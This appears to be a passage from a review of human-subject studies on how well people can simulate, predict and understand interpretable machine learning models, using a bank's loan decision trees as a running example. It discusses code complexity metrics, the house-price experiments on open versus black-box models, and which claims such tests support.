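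The evidence that accuracy falls as the number of operations rises is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Accuracy clearly fell for trees, but there was no clear trend within the regressions or within the networks. The operation counts of the regressions and networks also did not overlap, so it is hard to separate the effect of more steps from the effect of model type. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, but all the models of that size in their study were neural networks.

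Slips in arithmetic probably explain only part of the poor results. The worksheets require 47 operations for a two-input network and 9 for a two-input regression. If people were equally likely to slip at each step, and guessed after a slip, 64% accuracy on regressions would imply accuracy very close to 50% on networks, but the actual figure was 60%. A more likely explanation, which Slack and colleagues mention, is that some people did not understand the regression and network tasks at all. If so, clearer instructions might help more than a smaller model.

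### Descriptions of a self-driving car

An agent chooses a series of actions, such as when to change lanes, and its policy is the rule that determines the action in each situation. A reader may want to predict one action or to understand the whole policy. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) use the time a computer needs to choose an action as the measure for the first task, and the policy's size in bytes for the second. They first rewrite every policy as a sequence of basic operations, because a single ready-made command can carry out many of them. Without this step, policies of the same type but very different sizes got almost the same scores.

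The same policy can also be described in different forms. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) had 231 people on Mechanical Turk predict what a simulated car would do on a three-lane highway. Each person watched four eight-second clips and chose the car's next actions from five options. They then answered the same four questions again with one of four descriptions of the same policy logic: a decision tree, a program of if-else statements, a text, or a simplified text with indentation.

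With the tree, people got about 1.1 more of the four questions right than with the basic text and about 1.3 more than with the simplified text. The researchers also measured how much a description improved a confidence-weighted score. Each right answer added the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and each wrong answer subtracted it. Someone who got two of four right at 0.6 confidence without a description, then three right at 0.8 confidence with one, would improve by 1.6 − 0 = 1.6. Compared with the simplified text, the improvement was 2.5 points larger with trees and 1.4 points larger with programs.

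The ratings showed the opposite pattern. People found the simplified text more useful than the tree or the program, and rated the program as harder to use than the other three formats. No group answered the questions a second time without a description, so the experiment can compare the formats but can't show how much any of them helped beyond the effect of seeing the clips again.

Programming experience seems to affect which format works best. The 2022 paper reports that people with little experience of computer science predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. In a fuller account of the same experiment, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) claim only that these people's *relative* scores were better with the text. A cautious reading is that scores with trees and programs rose relative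 to scores with text as experience increased. Even this rests on only 46 participants who reported any experience, about a dozen per format. Comments from participants who reported none do support it. One called the program "functionally useless", and another said it made them doubt their first answer.

Neither account gives response times per question. Such times can mislead when a description is hard to read. *Why?* (2021) compared visual and text explanations of an agent, and several participants gave up on the text. The researchers had planned to compare response times but considered them skewed because the people who struggled most did not finish.

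### Fifty people and a Ms. Pac-Man tree

*ReShap* measured how quickly and accurately 50 people could infer the moves of a decision tree that played Ms. Pac-Man, in four situations. To build the tree, the researchers trained a neural network to play the game, reduced each screen to 16 numbers, and fitted the tree to the network's moves.

The 16 numbers have no names, so a typical question in the tree is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Anyone can answer that without learning anything about ghosts or pellets, as the designers acknowledge. The test therefore measures whether people can compare numbers and follow branches. In the published materials, the tree starts with feature 13, but the four questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so a reader could not get past the first node. Participants may have worked with a different version of the tree.

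Four trials with 50 people can show whether people do better than guessing, and which of the four questions was hardest. If 40 of the 50 got a question right, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be roughly 67% to 89%. But the results cannot show that the tree is easier to use than another model, because nobody used another model. The designers had also fitted a logistic regression to the same agent, and giving it to half the participants would have provided a comparison. Without one, it is hard to tell whether an average response time of 30 seconds, for example, is fast or slow.

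Four is also a small number of questions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, which did have a control group, people given explanations were faster in three scenarios and slower in the fourth, though none of the three gains in speed was significant. A test with only one or two of those scenarios could have given a different impression.

### Predicting a model without following its steps

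People sometimes predict a model's output without knowing how it works. Most readers could guess whether a large language model would classify a post as political, although nobody could do its calculations by hand. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, distinguish computational simplicity, which concerns the work a computer does, from cognitive simplicity, which concerns how hard the behaviour is for a person to grasp. They argue that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three criteria:

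- **Available:** the concept behind it comes to mind easily.
- **Compact:** people can think of it as a single concept.
- **Aligned:** people and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way.

One study tested whether people could predict how algorithms would rank political posts on social media. It involved 1,250 people and 25 algorithms, with about 50 people per algorithm. Participants studied a ranked feed for at least a minute, without any description of the algorithm. They then saw pairs of new posts and chose the one they thought the algorithm would rank higher, ten times with feedback and 30 times without.

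| Posts ranked by | Computation | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Simple count | None |
| Severe toxicity | Neural network | None |
| Most first-person pronouns | Simple count | Available |
| Likes minus 20 × retweets, divided by views | Short formula | Compact |
| Most likes, with some ranks swapped at random | Simple count plus noise | Aligned |

Average accuracy was 85% for the algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% for the rest. Guessing would give 50%. The lowest figure in the first group was 79.6%, and the highest in the second was 61.6%. Finding the right concept was the main obstacle. People who described their algorithm fully correctly got 97.5% of the answers right, but fewer than 1% of those with an algorithm that failed a criterion gave a description that closely matched it.

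This is good evidence that computational complexity alone does not make behaviour unpredictable. It does not conflict with the results on operation counts, because Slack and colleagues gave people the model and asked them to run it, while Popowski and colleagues asked people to discover a rule from examples. Someone who knew that the feed favoured first-person pronouns could count them. Tree A is also easy to apply from the printed page, but a person who saw only a list of its decisions might take a long time to notice that income determines which other fact matters.

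The claim that all three criteria are necessary is less secure. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which criteria. Random swaps limit the accuracy of even someone who knows the rule, so part of the effect of alignment follows from the design. In an earlier version of the experiment, people predicted a ranking by likes divided by views well above chance, although the researchers had classed it as not compact. The researchers found that participants were using other cues that happened to correlate with the ranking, and accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts without those correlations. They left this algorithm out of the final experiment, partly because a formula with two features was a borderline case.

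The pairs were also easy. Each consisted of a post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, so the 85% is weak evidence about posts that the algorithm ranks close together. For a bank's model, the equivalent would be borderline applicants, whose outcomes staff would probably find hardest to predict.

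## Can a syntactic score predict how people will perform?

A bank would save a lot of testing if a score could predict how well its staff will do with a model. Most of the data on this come from program code, where researchers have compared many scores with how people perform. A reader of code, like someone using a decision tree, has to follow conditions to work out what happens.

### Counting nesting and breaks in flow

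In 2017 SonarSource, a company that makes tools for checking code, introduced a score called Cognitive Complexity. It is unrelated to Lalor and Guo's score of the same name. Its main rules are:

- Add 1 for each break in the top-to-bottom flow, such as an "if" or a loop.
- Add 1 more for each level of nesting, meaning each structure that the "if" or loop sits inside.
- Add 1 for each run of the same logical operator, so "a and b and c" adds 1 and "a and b or c" adds 2.
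- Add nothing for shorthand that condenses several statements into one.

An "if" that contains a loop that contains another loop scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The same three structures one after another score 3. Cyclomatic complexity, an older score that counts the independent paths through the code, is 4 in both cases. Kushwaha, Srinivasa Ragavan and Roy (2025), in *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability*, explain that nesting and breaks are counted because they give the reader more to keep track of.

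Without the small additions for "else", tree A scores 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 as code. Tree B scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 if each question sits inside the previous one. If the programmer instead writes tree B as a flat chain of "else if" lines, which add nothing for nesting, it scores only 3. So the ranking of the two trees depends on how the programmer writes the code.

### How closely does the score follow performance?

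Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code*, collected data from ten earlier experiments. In those experiments, people provided about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets by working out outputs, answering questions, finding bugs or rating the code. The researchers averaged the results for each snippet, calculated their correlation with Cognitive Complexity within each experiment, and pooled the correlations.

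| Measure | Experiments | Snippets | Pooled correlation | Range | Pairs in the expected order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 | 68% |
| Correctness | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 | 54% |
| Rated ease | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 | 59% |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 50% |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 | 63% |

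The last column converts each correlation into the share of snippet pairs that the two measures put in the same order, which is more useful for choosing between two snippets. Most of the correlations were originally Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The researchers converted tau to the correlation r, and the usual formula for this is r = sin(πτ/2). By that formula, an r of 0.54 corresponds to a tau of 0.36. Ignoring ties, the two measures then agree on (1 + 0.36) / 2 = 68% of pairs. Someone who always picks the snippet with the lower score will therefore pick the one that people read faster about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance.

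Scores predict which of two snippets will be faster more reliably when the scores are far apart. If scores and times both follow a bell curve, the snippet with the lower score is faster in 59% of pairs whose scores differ by half a standard deviation, and in 82% of pairs whose scores differ by two standard deviations.

A correlation of 0.54 is high for this field. Muñoz Barón and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 121 other measures correlated with time, at 0.11. But the correlation varied widely across experiments, so it may not reach 0.54 on a new task.

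Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that the result for correctness is weak because people spent longer on the harder snippets and so still got them right, as in the rule-set experiments by Lage and colleagues.

The experiment on brain activity was too small to support firm conclusions. According to *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026), a later brain-imaging study found that some code measures predicted load in particular areas of the brain, but none predicted overall effort.

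The data also provide little evidence about complex code. SonarSource's tool flags code as too complex above a score of 15 by default, and only two of the ten experiments included any snippets above that. The results therefore can't justify 15 or any other limit.

### Comparing the score with a count of lines

Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the “Cognitive Complexity” Measure as a Predictor*, used the same data to check whether Cognitive Complexity predicts better than older measures. For each measure, they predicted every snippet's result from a statistical model fitted to the other snippets in the same experiment.

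Across the 13 sets of times, predictions from Cognitive Complexity had an average error of 13% to 50% of the mean time, with a median of 26%. A plain count of lines had the same median error, but its highest was 66%. Cognitive Complexity beat all the other measures in only one set. Adding it to models that already used older measures made almost no difference.

This may be because Cognitive Complexity contains little new information. In *An empirical study of the correlation of cognitive complexity-related code measures*, Lavazza (2021) found that a few older measures can reproduce Cognitive Complexity fairly accurately.

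An error of 26% is hard to judge by itself. If all the snippets in an experiment take about the same time, guessing the average for each one will also give a small error. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, compared predictions with similarly simple baselines, such as always giving the most common answer. They predicted ratings and correctness from 84 code features, and also tried large language models. They left out response times because they considered them too variable. In one dataset, the times ranged from 3 to 1,649 seconds.

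Models that predicted a value for a single snippet rarely beat the baselines. Predicting which of two snippets was easier, or whether they were about equal, worked much better. When predicting a group's average judgement, these models beat the baselines in 96.8% of the configurations tested. Results for individual developers were less consistent. Most of the data were ratings of code readability, so the evidence is stronger for opinions than for performance. Still, the results suggest that a bank should trust a score more when it ranks two trees than when it predicts a response time in seconds for one of them.

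### The same code with different readers

A score can also stop predicting performance when the readers change. In *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics*, Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto (2023) measured how long three Master's students in Italy took to find and fix bugs in 28 short sections of real programs. The students had similar skills, and models based on code measures predicted their times with an average error of about 30%.

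Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, gave the same code to seven Bachelor's students in Cyprus, who had taken different courses. This time they found no correlation between the code measures and the time taken. Students often differed greatly on the same section. One student took 7 minutes on a section that took another 20, and in eight cases one student fixed a bug that others failed to fix.

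Kapitsaki and colleagues conclude that a developer's skills matter much more than the code, and that the code's effect shows only when the readers are alike. This is plausible, but both studies were very small. Seven students attempted eight sections each, for a total of 56 attempts and an average of two per section, so one slow student could make an easy section look hard. With many more readers per section, the differences between readers would partly cancel out, and a correlation might appear. Another limitation is that the students in Cyprus reported their own times.

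For the bank, a score may therefore help predict the average time of a large group of staff, even if it is nearly useless for predicting one employee's time.

### Fitting a score to people's answers

Cognitive Complexity uses weights chosen by judgement. Another approach is to collect people's answers first and then look for a formula that fits them.

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, did this for generalized additive models. Such a model has a separate curve for each input and adds up their values. A bank's model might have one curve for income and another for age, and a reader could look at each as a plot. The researchers showed 57 people 144 plots without labels or context and asked them to rate the mental effort from 1 to 9.

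The best predictor was the number of kinks, the points where a curve turns from rising to falling or the reverse:

perceived load = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

The formula predicts a load of 3.9 for a curve with 4 kinks and 7.1 for one with 50. Because the formula uses a logarithm, going from one kink to two adds 0.56 points, while going from 11 to 12 adds only 0.11. The formula accounts for 86.4% of the variation in the plots' average ratings, a correlation of 0.93.

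The formula predicts individual choices less well. When people saw two plots and said which one took more effort, the formula agreed with them 75.4% of the time, disagreed 15.6% of the time and rated the plots equal in the rest. But even the average ratings agreed with only 80.3% of the choices, so the formula came close to the best anyone could do without knowing who was choosing.

These are all opinions about effort, and a jagged line may only look difficult. Kruschel and colleagues report a preliminary analysis in which more people misread values from the plots with higher predicted load. That is more relevant to performance, but it only tests reading a value from one curve, whereas a person who applies the whole additive model has to read every curve and add up the results.

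*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* (Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues, 2024) came closer to what a bank needs. The researchers used decision trees to teach people to recognise suspected cancer cases that needed further tests. More rules give people more knowledge but can also overload them, so the researchers wanted to find the best set to teach. They found that comprehension was related to the tree's characteristics, and trained a machine learning model to predict comprehension and help choose a tree.

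The researchers then tried the approach on data about Crohn's disease, a bowel disease, and found that it significantly improved people's understanding and classifications. This is a stronger test than a correlation, because they applied the predictions to a new subject and measured how people did. But the model type and the task stayed the same, so the result doesn't show that the predictor would work for rule sets, or for people who have the tree in front of them and don't need to learn it.

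### Choosing between two packing plans

Fitted scores have also been tried on the solutions that an algorithm produces. Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Interpretability*, studied a packing problem in which the aim is to fit as much as possible into bins of limited size. Several solutions can be equally good but look very different. The researchers showed 73 people pairs of equally good solutions and asked which was easier to understand. They tested three measures of complexity:

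- **Distance from a simple method:** how many placements differ from those of someone who fills the largest bin first, always taking the largest item that fits.
- **Composition:** how unusual the contents of each bin are, where the simplest bins are meant to hold few items and be almost full or almost empty.
- **Visual disorder:** how far the bins and items on the screen are from being sorted by size.

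On each of the three measures, people tended to choose the simpler solution. When the two solutions scored equally on the measures, people chose the one on the right 45% of the time. That share fell by 7.6 percentage points when the right-hand solution was one standard deviation more complex in distance from the simple method, by 5.7 points for composition and by 8.8 points for visual disorder. These effects were reliable but small, and the measures together accounted for about 8% of the variation in choices.

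Pegler and colleagues argue that many of the unexplained choices could also have systematic causes, because 64 of the 73 people (88%) gave consistent answers to three linked pairs. Someone is inconsistent if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But people who choose at random are consistent 75% of the time, since only two of the eight possible sets of answers are inconsistent. The 88% is therefore weak evidence that the unexplained choices had systematic causes.

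The researchers first tuned the composition measure to three simple indices of their own, which gave a penalty of 3.8 units for each additional item in a bin. When they fitted the measure to choices from an earlier group of 73 people, the penalty fell to 0.04. Other parts of the measure also changed, so the two figures aren't fully comparable, but the number of items seems to have mattered much less to people than the researchers had assumed.

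The results for response time were weaker. People chose about 4% faster for each standard deviation by which the two solutions differed in distance from the simple method. The other two measures had no reliable effect, although all three had seemed to speed people up in the earlier group. Lasting differences between people accounted for about 60% of the variation in log response times, much more than anything about the solutions.

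Even a strong effect here would not show that people can use a simple solution faster, because response time measured how long they took to choose between two options, which depends largely on how different the options are. Two trees might each take a minute to apply, but if one is clearly neater, a person could pick it in three seconds. Choosing between two almost identical small trees could take longer than applying either. Pegler and colleagues recommend that future studies have people complete unfinished solutions, check constraints or find errors, and measure accuracy and completion time.

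### When a prediction carries over

Scores seem to work best when the material varies little. In the study of additive models, the plots differed only in the shape of one line, and a single count predicted their average ratings very well. Code also varies in its names, comments and familiar patterns, and the correlation between scores and ratings of code was only −0.29.

How well a score predicts people's responses also depends on the task. For example, the number of leaves predicted people's opinions of the animal trees well, but it predicted how long they took to classify an animal less well. There is little evidence that any single score, including a count of operations, can be used to compare different types of model.

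If a bank has tested a score on its own loan officers, with trees about the size of tree A, it can reasonably use that score to rank similar trees for the same officers. It would need a new test before using the score for rule sets, for auditors who check whole models, or for customers who want to know why they were refused.

### Measuring a few models instead of all of them

A bank doesn't have to choose between testing every model and testing none. In their 2018 study, Lage and colleagues used people's response times to guide the search for a model, in a way that keeps the number of tests small:

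1. Train many models and keep those that are accurate enough.
2. Pick one, have people work out its outputs for a sample of cases, and record their mean response time. The model's score is a fixed maximum time minus this mean, or zero if the mean is above the maximum.
3. Estimate the response times of the untested models from those of similar models that people have already used, along with how uncertain each estimate is.
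4. Test the model with the lowest value of estimated time minus uncertainty, and repeat from step 3.

Suppose the estimate is 12 seconds for one tree, with an uncertainty of 1 second, and 14 seconds for another, with an uncertainty of 5 seconds. Subtracting the uncertainty from each estimate gives 11 and 9 seconds, so people test the second tree next. It is probably slower, but it has a better chance of being much faster than expected.

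Nobody can work through a neural network quickly, so the researchers fitted a small surrogate tree to the network's behaviour around each case and timed people using the tree.

A search that uses the wrong complexity score can choose a model that ranks poorly on the right one. In a comparison of four scores (average path length, average number of different facts on a path, number of nodes and number of facts used), the best model on one score sometimes ranked far down the list on another. In simulations, calculating the right score for a small number of cases led to better choices than calculating the wrong one for 1,000.

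This suggests that a few response times from real people could be more useful than an exact score that measures the wrong thing. The simulations probably overstate how well the human test works, because response times vary from person to person, while a calculated score is exact for each case. When people took the tests, the results leaned towards different scores for different datasets, although the groups were very small.

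A bank with 50 accurate trees could first use a score to drop the trees that are clearly more complex than the rest, since the score is most likely to be right about them. It could then time its staff using a handful of the others.

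## Does a good test result show that someone understands the model?

Suppose a new employee at the bank applies tree A to 50 applications and gets every output right. The employee could have done this by answering one question at a time, as if filling in a form. An employee who works this way may never notice that tree A does not use missed payments when income is €30,000 or less. An applicant who earns €24,000, missed six payments last year and has a guarantor gets the loan. "Grant" is the right answer in a test of forward simulation, but an employee who gives it may not realise that the tree could easily be wrong about this applicant.

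For some purposes, staff don't need to know whether the model they apply is any good. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, give decision rules for field workers as an example of models that should be easy to simulate. If a bank wants every branch to apply the same rule in the same way, and another department checks the rule, then participant accuracy measures what the bank needs from its branch staff.

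Harder tasks can also test more than the ability to follow a path. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) combines forward simulation with a task in which people change a fact to get a different output, and treats both as tests of whether people have an accurate mental model of the AI's logic. The choice of task can affect the result. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), one of five methods of explaining a model's outputs clearly helped people only when the questions were about changed inputs. The survey by Piltaver and colleagues asked people to find something unusual in a tree, which tests even more than these tasks do.

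But a person who can look at tree A can answer even a question about changed inputs mechanically, by finding a "grant" leaf and reading off the conditions above it. None of these tasks requires the person to judge whether the model's output is good.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk. They preregistered the experiments, which means that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a linear model. The model used either two facts (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The open model with two facts was

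price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation of the model differed between groups.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then took a test on twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth of them worked without a model. The table shows average results from the 2021 published version for the ten ordinary apartments in the test.

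| Measure | Open, 2 facts | Open, 8 facts | Black box, 2 facts | Black box, 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 |
| Distance of own estimate from the model's prediction | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 |

As the researchers had expected, people predicted the small open model best (p < 0.001). But few of them can have done the arithmetic every time, because anyone who did would have been within $50,000 of the rounded prediction. Showing people all eight weights of the large model didn't help, and they were the worst of the four groups at predicting their model.

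The researchers had also expected people to follow the small open model more closely than the large black box on ordinary apartments, where following the model was a good idea, but they found no significant difference (p = 0.5). The sample was large enough to conclude that any improvement is unlikely to exceed about $10,000, less than 1% of the average price. Averaged over both model sizes, people with an open model strayed about $12,000 further from its predictions than people with a black box did (p = 0.016).

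The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a large mistake. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overprices small apartments with many bathrooms. It priced one of the two, an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, at $1.5 million. People with a black box lowered this to about $1.30 million on average, while people with an open model lowered it only to about $1.43 million. The open-model group departed significantly less from the model's price (p = 0.003), the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

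The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and had sold for $649,000. The small model predicted $1.19 million. The results for this apartment are less consistent. People with open models made larger errors in estimating the true price (p < 0.001), but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's prediction, or further from it, than those of the other groups.

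A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results.

### Was it too much information?

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw a model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

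Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and ends at $1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The small open model and the large black box again did not differ significantly. But this time people with open models were no worse at catching the large mistakes.

One of the two reasons Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest for the change is information overload, by which they mean an overload of visual attention, not working memory. A screen full of weights may draw attention away from the apartment, so people fail to notice its three bathrooms. In the third experiment, people had already looked closely at each apartment before any weights appeared.

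The other possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who could predict the small open model well were therefore looking at a number close to its inflated price. If this explanation is right, being able to predict the model well made people worse at correcting its errors.

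The fourth experiment had 800 participants, used only the small model, and left out the guess. Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table gives the participants' average estimates for two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

| Floor area | Model's prediction | Open, no warning | Black box, no warning | Open, warning | Black box, warning |
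|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 sq ft | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 sq ft | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

People with the open model again corrected it less when they weren't warned (p < 0.001 for both apartments), but the difference was no longer significant for either apartment with the warning. Nobody had made a guess, so anchoring on one can't be the whole explanation.

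The result is consistent with information overload but doesn't establish it as the cause. People may instead have found the open model more convincing and so not looked for mistakes, and a warning would probably have removed the difference in that case too. Overload should also be worse with eight weights than with two, but in the first experiment the number of facts had no significant effect on how far people departed from the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment. The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for its cause, but it comes from very few apartments, all of which involve the same flaw in the model.

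The weights did help the researchers find the flaw. They designed the odd apartments after noticing how much the model adds to the price for a bathroom. They were looking for a weakness, whereas the participants were estimating prices. An open model may let people see when it will fail, but those who use it for routine cases won't necessarily look.

### Predicting well and naming the wrong rule

People who apply a model correctly because they understand its rule should usually be able to state the rule. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, compared how well people could apply a rule and state it. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a coloured overlay to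 know where to look. For one group the overlay covered the right stretch. For the other groups the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch.

Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's output for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap | People | Average accuracy | Stated the rule correctly | Stated a wrong rule | Stated no rule |
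|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

With a fully correct overlay, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, an accuracy of 0.8 or more. Luck can't explain this, since a guesser has a 0.6% chance of doing so well. Only 12 of the 23 stated the rule correctly, while nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. Stating the rule and scoring well were still clearly related, since 12 of the 14 people who stated the rule (86%) reached 0.8, compared with 11 of the 37 who didn't state it (30%).

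Baer and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the mismatch. People may have learned to use the overlay, for example by linking the shape under the colour to a class, without forming an accurate idea of the AI's rule. Prediction and explanation would then be separate abilities. Or people may have known the rule but failed to put it into words, which would make the written answers a weak measure of what they knew.

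Some evidence supports the second reading. The answers were short and the curves were abstract, so patterns were hard to describe. The two coders initially disagreed about 27 of the 200 answers. A brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct, so the coding may have credited some people with more insight than they had. Prediction is also a noisy measure. Someone who gets 80% of such curves right in the long run will score below 16 out of 20 in 37% of tests.

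In the 85% group, 17 people stated the rule, but only 8 of them reached 0.8. This is weaker evidence than it seems that knowing the rule and judging curves are separate abilities, because part of the overlay pointed to the wrong place. Someone could know the rule exactly and still misjudge a curve because the overlay led them to look slightly to one side.

Noise probably doesn't explain all nine people who predicted well but described something other than the rule. Some of them likely had a method that worked without having a correct account of the rule, but one written question per person isn't enough to tell how many.

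A better test would use cases where the stated rule and the real one give different outputs. Suppose an employee gets 48 of 50 applications right from memory and says that tree A "refuses people who have missed payments". The experimenter can present several applications from low earners who have missed payments and have a guarantor. If the employee answers "refuse", they do follow the rule they stated, and the original 50 applications included too few such people to reveal the error. If the employee answers "grant", the description was badly worded.

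People's own ratings are a poor substitute for such a test. At 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% at 55% overlap, although each group as a whole predicted little better than chance. *Evaluating Explainable AI* also reports that ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped people in simulation tests.

### Reading more into a model than it contains

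People can also misunderstand a model by drawing conclusions that the available information doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw explanations of a decision tree or a logistic regression that predicted the risk of disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index.

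For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them. For example, a bar chart showed how important each measurement was to the model overall. Participants could use it to check whether glucose was the most important, but not whether a higher BMI raises the predicted risk, because the chart shows the size of an effect and not its direction.

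| Explanation | Correct about what it stated |
|---|---|
| Map of outputs for two measurements | 85% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% |
| Example of a change that would alter the output | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that the explanation left open. Accuracy was highest for the examples of changes, at 39%, and significantly lower for the other three. People who judged the open statements wrongly were more confident than people who judged them correctly, and the difference was significant for the bar chart and the model itself.

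Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading, but their evidence for a general trade-off is modest. They tested only four kinds of explanation, with different statements for each. The map and the bar chart, which people understood best and rated as easiest, also misled them more than the examples of changes did. But the model itself was both hard to understand and easy to misread, which doesn't fit the pattern.

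It is also unclear how much of the problem was misreading. On average, people chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four. Some may have assumed that a survey question must have a definite answer. Others may have chosen "cannot infer" because they felt unsure, which would partly explain why the people who answered correctly were less confident.

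The study gives stronger evidence that understanding what an explanation states did not stop people from reading too much into it. Participants who got more of the settled statements right did not do significantly better on the open ones. A standard test of tree A would miss this problem, because the tree answers every question in the test. Participants who saw the decision tree tended to assume that the fact at the root mattered most, which need not be true. An employee who makes the same assumption about income in tree A can still classify every applicant correctly.

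### Which claims does a test support?

If bank staff get 95% of their answers right with tree A, the result is evidence that these people can apply this tree to similar questions under the conditions of the test, but broader claims need other evidence.

| Claim | What to measure | Example with tree A |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have insight into the model | Whether they can describe its general behaviour and predict where it will fail | Ask for an applicant whom the tree accepts but a careful lender would refuse |
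| Staff trust the model to the right degree | How often they follow its good outputs and override its bad ones | Mix in past applicants for whom the tree's output was clearly wrong |
| Staff make better decisions with the model | How their decisions turn out, compared with those of staff without it and with the tree alone | Use past loans for which the bank knows whether the borrower repaid |

Asking people how confident they are in a model is not enough to measure their trust in it. In the first house-price experiment, people using the small open model rated their confidence in it 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people using the large black box rated theirs, but they followed their model no more closely. The difference in confidence disappeared in the second experiment.

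If the goal is better decisions, comparing people who use the model with the model alone matters as much as comparing them with people who have no model. On ordinary apartments, people without a model were wrong by $331,000 on average. With a model, the average error was between $232,000 and $248,000, depending on how the researchers presented it. The two-fact model's predictions for the same apartments were off by only about $178,000. Having a model made people much more accurate, but they would have done better by accepting its price every time. On the real apartment with too many bathrooms, however, people without a model came closest to the true price. A bank that tested tree A only on typical applicants could conclude that staff should never override it, because the test would leave out the applicants for whom their judgement is most useful.
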